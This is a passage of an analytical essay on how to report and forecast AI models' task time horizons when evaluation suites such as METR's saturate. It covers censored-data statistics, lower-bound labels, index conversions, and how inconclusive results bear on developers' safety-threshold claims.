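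Another way to justify a lower bound is to test the model only on tasks at least that long. TH1.1 has five tasks of 16 hours or more. A model with a 50 percent chance on each would pass all five in a single round of attempts 3 percent of the time, so five passes are reasonable evidence that its horizon is at least 16 hours. It would pass four or more 19 percent of the time, so four passes would not be enough to establish that bound. Even with five passes, the bound depends on the tasks being typical of their length and on METR having estimated their human times correctly.

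### Lower bounds in a trend

Statisticians call a value censored when they know only that it lies above or below some limit. When a model's time horizon is censored, forecasters often record the limit as if it were a measurement, or leave the model out. Both mistakes tend to make progress look slower than it is.

Suppose the typical horizon doubles every 131 days, from 1 hour to 32 hours over six release dates. On each date, two developers each release a model, one with twice the typical horizon and the other with half. The suite can measure horizons up to 16 hours, so it gives exact figures for ten of the twelve models. The other two have true horizons of 32 and 64 hours, but the evaluator reports both as "at least 16". The table shows the resulting straight lines on a logarithmic scale.

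| Treatment of the two strongest models | Doubling time | Trend on the last date | Wait until the trend reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| True horizons, if somebody knew them | 131 days | 32 hours | 312 days |
| Entered as 16 hours | 161 days | 20 hours | 498 days |
| Dropped | 162 days | 19 hours | 510 days |
| Treated as censored | 142 days | 26 hours | about 380 days |

Entering 16 hours for the models lowers the end of the trend line. Dropping the models also lowers it, though less visibly, because only the weaker models remain from the last two dates. Either way, the forecast date for a month of work is about six months too late.

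The censored analysis searches for the line that makes all the reports most probable together:

log-likelihood = Σ ln f(measured value) + Σ ln(1 − F(limit))

f is the probability density that the line and the scatter around it give to a measured horizon, and F is the probability of a horizon below the limit. A report of "at least 16 hours" is therefore evidence for lines that put the model above 16 hours, but not for any particular value above that. The fitted trend is still somewhat slow, because "at least 16" is much less informative than "64". METR's Kwa suggested the same survival analysis for failed human attempts.

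If the evaluator has published a full interval, the forecaster should use it instead of the limit alone. On a logarithmic scale, the interval for Opus 4.6 is about 1.8 times as wide as the one for GPT-5. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance would therefore give Opus 4.6 a little under a third of GPT-5's weight in the trend. The forecast would still use the 12-hour estimate, but would not treat it as exact.

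Dropping saturated tests causes a similar error within a single model's estimate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task Astra can do without writing out its reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT). Astra had nearly saturated the suite, so the post gives a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Removing all the saturated benchmarks lowered the estimate to 9.2 minutes. The post warns that this is probably too low because it excludes the tests on which Astra did best.

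The same group's earlier median forecast was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Even the bottom of Astra's wide range is above that, so the lower bound is enough to settle the forecast even though the exact horizon is unknown.

### Four statements relabelled

| Original claim | Label | Reworded claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon | Lower bound only | Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of at least about 5 hours on METR's software tasks, with a best estimate of 12 hours |
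| METR's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable | None, because it describes the suite | TH1.1 gives no exact horizon above 16 hours, so any "at least" figure must come from the model's own results |
| GPT-6 Astra has a week-long horizon, according to its index score | Converted from another index | Astra's index score corresponds to a 50 percent horizon of 21 to 57 hours, if the relation found in weaker models still holds |
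| OpenAI has an automated research intern for tasks of a few days | Expert judgement | OpenAI judges that its agents can do some well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction |

The interval for the Opus 4.6 figure extends to 66 hours, so the suite does not set an upper limit on the model's time horizon, although METR's reanalyses mostly support the lower bound. If the interval ended below 30 hours, the figure would be a measurement on tasks whose lengths were estimated.

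METR's notice is well worded and describes only what the suite can measure. But METR added it on the day it listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so a reader could easily mistake it for a finding that the model has a horizon of at least 16 hours.

A converted horizon should be stated with its conversion rule, the date of the index scores and the success rate. Naam's converted 80 percent horizon for the strongest models of 1 September is 26.7 hours. If the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is the same as GPT-5's, the 50 percent horizon is 147 hours. That is more than two and a half times the top of Astra's range, even though both estimates come from the same index. Two analysts using the same index can therefore disagree about whether the best models can do a week of work or nearly a month.

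High index scores also don't guarantee acceptable work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

The phrase "a week of work" can need a different label in another source. Faisal's headline about "a week's worth of human work" describes results from METR's newest suite, in which the human times for long tasks are estimates. If the suite has enough tasks longer than a week, the claim would be labelled as measured on estimated tasks. Otherwise it would be labelled as a lower bound. The headline also omits the success rate, which could change the number of hours by a factor of ten.

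The label "expert judgement" applies to OpenAI's claim that it reached its research-intern goal, even though OpenAI wrote that it had done so "according to our measurements". Its post reports success rates, but an AI classifier judged the outcomes and the human times are estimates. The definition of an intern includes no success rate, so "including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days" could be true even if agents only occasionally succeed at such tasks. OpenAI also gives no calculation linking its measurements to tasks that take several days.

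OpenAI's later figures allow a rough check of the claim. Extending the October success rates with METR's formula gives agents about a 17 percent chance of finishing a 24-hour task without help. This extrapolates to tasks at least three times as long as any in the data and excludes the human direction that OpenAI's definition allows, so it doesn't refute the claim. Still, it shows that "can carry out" may mean much less than "usually completes unaided".

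### Safety claims after a test has saturated

AI developers' safety policies often require stronger protections once a model passes a capability threshold. A test can show that a model is below the threshold only if a model above it would probably have scored differently. This is no longer true once a test suite has saturated, so "not shown to exceed the threshold" then doesn't imply "below the threshold".

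Suppose a policy sets its threshold at a 200-hour horizon, and an evaluator runs each model once on each of five 22-hour tasks. If their success curves are as shallow as Opus 4.6's, a model with a 20-hour horizon passes 49 percent of them and a model with a 200-hour horizon passes 79 percent. If the evaluator treats three or fewer passes as proof of safety, the 200-hour model will be declared safe 28 percent of the time, even though it has reached the threshold.

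The following wordings would fit a threshold of 40 hours.

| Evidence | Accurate wording |
|---|---|
| Interval of 3 to 12 hours | Below the threshold on tasks like those tested |
| Interval of 5.3 to 66 hours | Not shown to be above or below the threshold |
| Interval of 100 to 600 hours, on tasks long enough to support it | Above the threshold on tasks like those tested |
| No upper limit from tests, but staff think the model is weaker | The tests set no upper limit; staff judge that the model is below the threshold |

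A claim of "below" should also allow for errors that the interval doesn't cover. For a 40-hour threshold, the upper end of the interval should be no higher than about 17 hours, which leaves room for ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for a shared error in the human times.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 kept its test results separate from its judgement. The tests set no upper limit, but METR judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects of several weeks. A summary that reported only this judgement would hide the lack of an upper limit in the test results.

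A developer can also understate how close it is to a threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in early November, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The company's policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra read METR's assessment of Anthropic as showing that the company had already crossed it. "May imminently meet" suggests that the company is still below the threshold. METR's range of about 1.3 to 3, measured from a somewhat different baseline period, can't show that, so "may already have met" would describe the evidence better.

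Developers could prevent some of these disputes by committing to an interpretation in advance. STREAM asks them to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would disprove their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions before testing. If no result on a saturated suite could rule the capability out, the developer would have to admit this before testing.

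When test results are inconclusive, someone must still decide how to handle the model. OpenAI faced this decision on 7 August, when preliminary evidence suggested that Astra "may have" critical cyber capabilities under its safety policy. The company restricted work with the model to higher-security research environments without waiting for proof. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but larger allocations to other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

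This is some evidence that a company can act on an unresolved result without leaving its computers idle. It doesn't measure the loss from delaying work on the strongest model, which could be much larger. Treating every unresolved result as a crossed threshold would also soon put every leading model under the strictest rules. A reasonable compromise is to apply the stricter protections temporarily, with a deadline for building a harder test or gathering other evidence. This removes the strong incentive developers would have to keep an easy test if "not shown to exceed" the threshold counted as "below" it.

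### Whether readers would ignore the labels

Readers may stop noticing warnings that appear everywhere. Critics of California's required warnings, which cover hundreds of chemicals, have long complained that shoppers no longer pay attention to them. METR's graph has had a similar problem. METR answers the common misreadings on its results page, and Kwa published a long list of limitations in January. Yet in November, according to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review still described the original plot as often misinterpreted. Newsroom America's own summary describes METR's suite as tasks "that humans had also completed", and two sentences later mentions added tasks whose human times are estimates.

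By late 2026 the problem would be worse, because almost every figure for the strongest models would have one of the weaker labels. A label such as "lower bound only" doesn't help readers compare the dots on a chart if every dot has it.

A good label changes the claim itself. If a report says "at least 5 hours" instead of "12 hours", readers who skip the footnotes still come away with a claim the data support. Labels in a data file don't depend on anyone's attention, provided that the forecaster's software treats values marked as censored differently from measured ones.

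Short labels can also mislead, because a hurried reader may remember "at least 5 hours" as "about 5 hours" and underestimate the model. In a safety decision, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, so the headline should include the best estimate as well as the bound. The seven reporting items can go in a note underneath. An evaluator could test this cheaply by showing a few hundred readers the same result in different formats and asking whether the model might be able to do a 40-hour task.
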